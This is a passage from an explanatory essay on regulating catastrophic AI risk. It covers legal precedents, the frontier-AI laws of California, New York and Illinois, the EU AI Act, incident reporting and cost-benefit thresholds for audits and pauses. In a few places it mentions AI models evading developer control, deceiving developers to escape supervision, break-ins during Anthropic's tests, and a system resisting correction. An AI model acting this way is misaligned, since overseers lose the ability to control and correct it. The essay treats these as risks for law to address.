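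The US Supreme Court has allowed an agency to count a small, uncertain danger as zero. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak. Environmental groups objected that nobody could be sure of this, but in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) the Court upheld the assumption. The Court noted that the Commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and been cautious in its other estimates. It added that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

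That ruling does not let an agency ignore a danger it has never examined. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to let the same commission dismiss a terrorist attack on a waste store as too speculative to study. But three years later another appeals court sided with the commission in a similar case.

The law can also stop an agency from acting on a small danger. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, four of the nine Supreme Court justices concluded that the workplace safety agency had to find a significant risk before it could regulate. They suggested that a 1 in a billion chance of death was clearly not significant, and that a reasonable person might well consider 1 in 1,000 significant. Most estimates of the danger from AI are far above 1 in a billion, but an agency would have to persuade a court that those estimates were more than guesses.

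Phillips-Robins proposed three reforms:

- Circular A-4 would tell agencies how to assess catastrophic risks, using numbers together with a detailed explanation in words.
- A set of principles would discourage agencies from ignoring a danger merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold.
- Each relevant agency would send the White House an annual plan with expert estimates of the dangers in its field and proposals for reducing them.

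The explanation in words is a safeguard against Pascal's mugger. An official may reasonably believe a claim that a programme will save ten lives, but should suspect a mistake in the evaluation if the programme's supporters say it will save billions. Phillips-Robins points out that in some statistical models, a larger promised benefit should lower the expected benefit when the estimate behind it is unreliable.

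His annual plans would cost little, but they may not have much effect. He points out that American agencies already have to hold yearly meetings about their priorities, and that these seem to have become a formality. The first reform is not in force, because the White House revised Circular A-4 in 2023 but restored the 2003 version in 2025.

### What the AI laws require

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their definitions and requirements as nearly identical. The first was California's SB 53, which a State Assembly analysis called "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

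All three laws use the definition of catastrophic risk in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the Californian text. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
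- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models, which outsiders could not otherwise see.

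The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for reporting incidents. It also requires large developers to file an ownership statement and share the cost of the office that supervises them. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars an auditor with a financial interest in the developer and forbids any payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer must publish the auditor's report with sensitive parts removed.

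The European Union's AI Act covers "systemic risk", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines as including foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

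| Law | Applies from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

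All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the Illinois penalties and the later date for audits. The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest state penalty for one violation. The state penalties alone would hardly deter such a company, though bad publicity might.

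### Accidents that the state laws miss

The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some kinds of accident. If a model used by 1,000 hospitals began to recommend slightly wrong doses and killed hundreds of patients, this would probably not count, because the model would not have evaded anyone's control and an unintentional error is not murder. Slow harm is also excluded, since the damage must come from a single incident. Most of the losses in the Flash Crash would be excluded too, because the laws do not count a fall in share prices as damage to property. The European definition could cover all three cases.

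The reporting rules are narrower still. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means actual injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to escape supervision and clearly raises the danger. The four break-ins during Anthropic's tests would probably not have qualified, because they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The states could learn more by collecting reports of near misses, as aviation regulators do.

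They could also share their findings sooner. The three states keep individual reports confidential and plan to publish anonymised summaries once a year. A yearly summary would probably have come too late for the crew that crashed in Virginia in 1974.

The definition of a frontier model, one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, leaves another gap. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, a dangerous model could fall below that threshold. California requires a yearly review of the definition, starting by January 2027.

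### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

None of the four laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The closest thing to one is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose working group chairs included Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. Companies may follow the code or show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models (European Commission, *GPAI code of practice*).

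A company that signs the code promises to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, add a safety margin, and proceed only if the risk is acceptable. But the company defines "acceptable" itself, and may give its estimate as a word such as "moderate". HSE specifies a frequency for an accident that kills 50 people. The American states use almost the same number of people but specify no frequency, and the EU lets the developer choose, subject to the Commission's supervision.

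Leaving out a numerical limit makes sense because a developer could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 by hiring an optimistic forecaster, and no regulator could prove the forecaster wrong. The Illinois audit avoids this problem because an auditor can check whether a company followed its published plan, but a company can still pass by carefully following a bad plan.

Letting each developer judge for itself also creates a problem that Shulman and Thornley call the winner's curse, in which those who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to go ahead. Suppose five companies could each release a model that is too dangerous, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one will release it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Even a shared list of required tests would help, because the most optimistic company could not set its own standard.

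International agreement is at an early stage. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

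### How likely a catastrophe must be to justify each measure

Some measures are worth having even if AI never causes a catastrophe, because they reduce ordinary losses. Others make sense only if the danger is substantial. The figures below are rough illustrations that count only people now alive.

| Measure | Main cost | Chance of catastrophe needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of incidents and near misses | Staff time | None, if they prevent enough ordinary faults |
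| Backups and practice in working by hand | Wages, drills and spare equipment | None, if ordinary outages are common enough |
| Audits and outside tests | $1 billion a year | About 1 in a million a year, if they remove 1% of the danger |
| A one-year worldwide pause | A year's delay to AI's benefits | 0.75% to 7.5% in total, if it removes a tenth of the danger |
| A permanent ban | All of AI's later benefits | About 2% to 29% in total, if it removes all the danger |

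A hospital can do the calculation in the second row itself. Suppose it spends £200,000 a year on paper records and drills, which would save it £3 million in an outage, and the chance of an outage is one in ten each year. The preparation saves £300,000 a year on average, which is more than it costs, even without counting any protection against a collapse.

The figure for audits values each life at $10 million. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 40 times the chance required to justify the audits. Audits would therefore be worth $1 billion a year even if they removed much less than 1% of the danger, as long as they did not add to it by giving companies false confidence.

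Justifying a pause takes a higher probability of catastrophe because a pause delays medicines and other benefits. On Bostrom's figures, a one-year pause must cut the risk of extinction by 0.075 to 0.75 percentage points, depending on how quickly superintelligence would reduce deaths. If the pause removes a tenth of the risk, the risk must be 0.75% to 7.5%, the range in the table. If it removes only a hundredth, the risk must be 7.5% to 75%. People who disagree about a pause may therefore disagree more about what researchers would achieve during it than about the size of the risk.

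The range for a ban comes from Jones's limits on acceptable risk, and its high end assumes that AI would halve the death rate as well as raise incomes.

Premise 7 is easiest to defend for the first two measures, but they mainly protect against failures that people can see and recover from. A hospital that can work by hand will survive a faulty model, and a country whose hospitals can all do this will be harder to bring down. The same two measures would give much less protection against a system that actively resisted correction. Measures that address that danger more directly, such as long pauses, need a higher probability of catastrophe to justify them.

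Governments may restrict AI without settling on a probability of catastrophe. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models.

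### How regulation could add to the danger

Restrictions can keep useful tools from defenders. Suppose attackers use a freely downloadable model to find ten serious software flaws a month, and a better model would let defenders repair eight of those ten first. A safety review that delays the better model for three months would leave 24 flaws open that defenders could have repaired. One remedy is to give vetted users access first and widen it gradually, which the EU code lists among its examples. Banning access by nationality undermines this remedy, because it can exclude foreign hospitals and power companies that run the same software as American ones.

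Regulation can also concentrate power. If complying with a law costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 4% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $50 billion spends 0.04%. Small developers may give up, leaving more of society dependent on a few models that could fail together. This is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main objections to limiting advanced AI to a few companies. The state laws largely avoid the problem by placing their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The objection applies much more strongly to a licence that every developer would need.

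This argument is strongest against a worldwide ban, which someone would have to enforce. As long as training an advanced model takes a huge data centre, inspectors could do this by watching a limited number of buildings. If training became cheap enough to do almost anywhere, they would have to watch far more people, which would bring back the danger of a permanent dictatorship.
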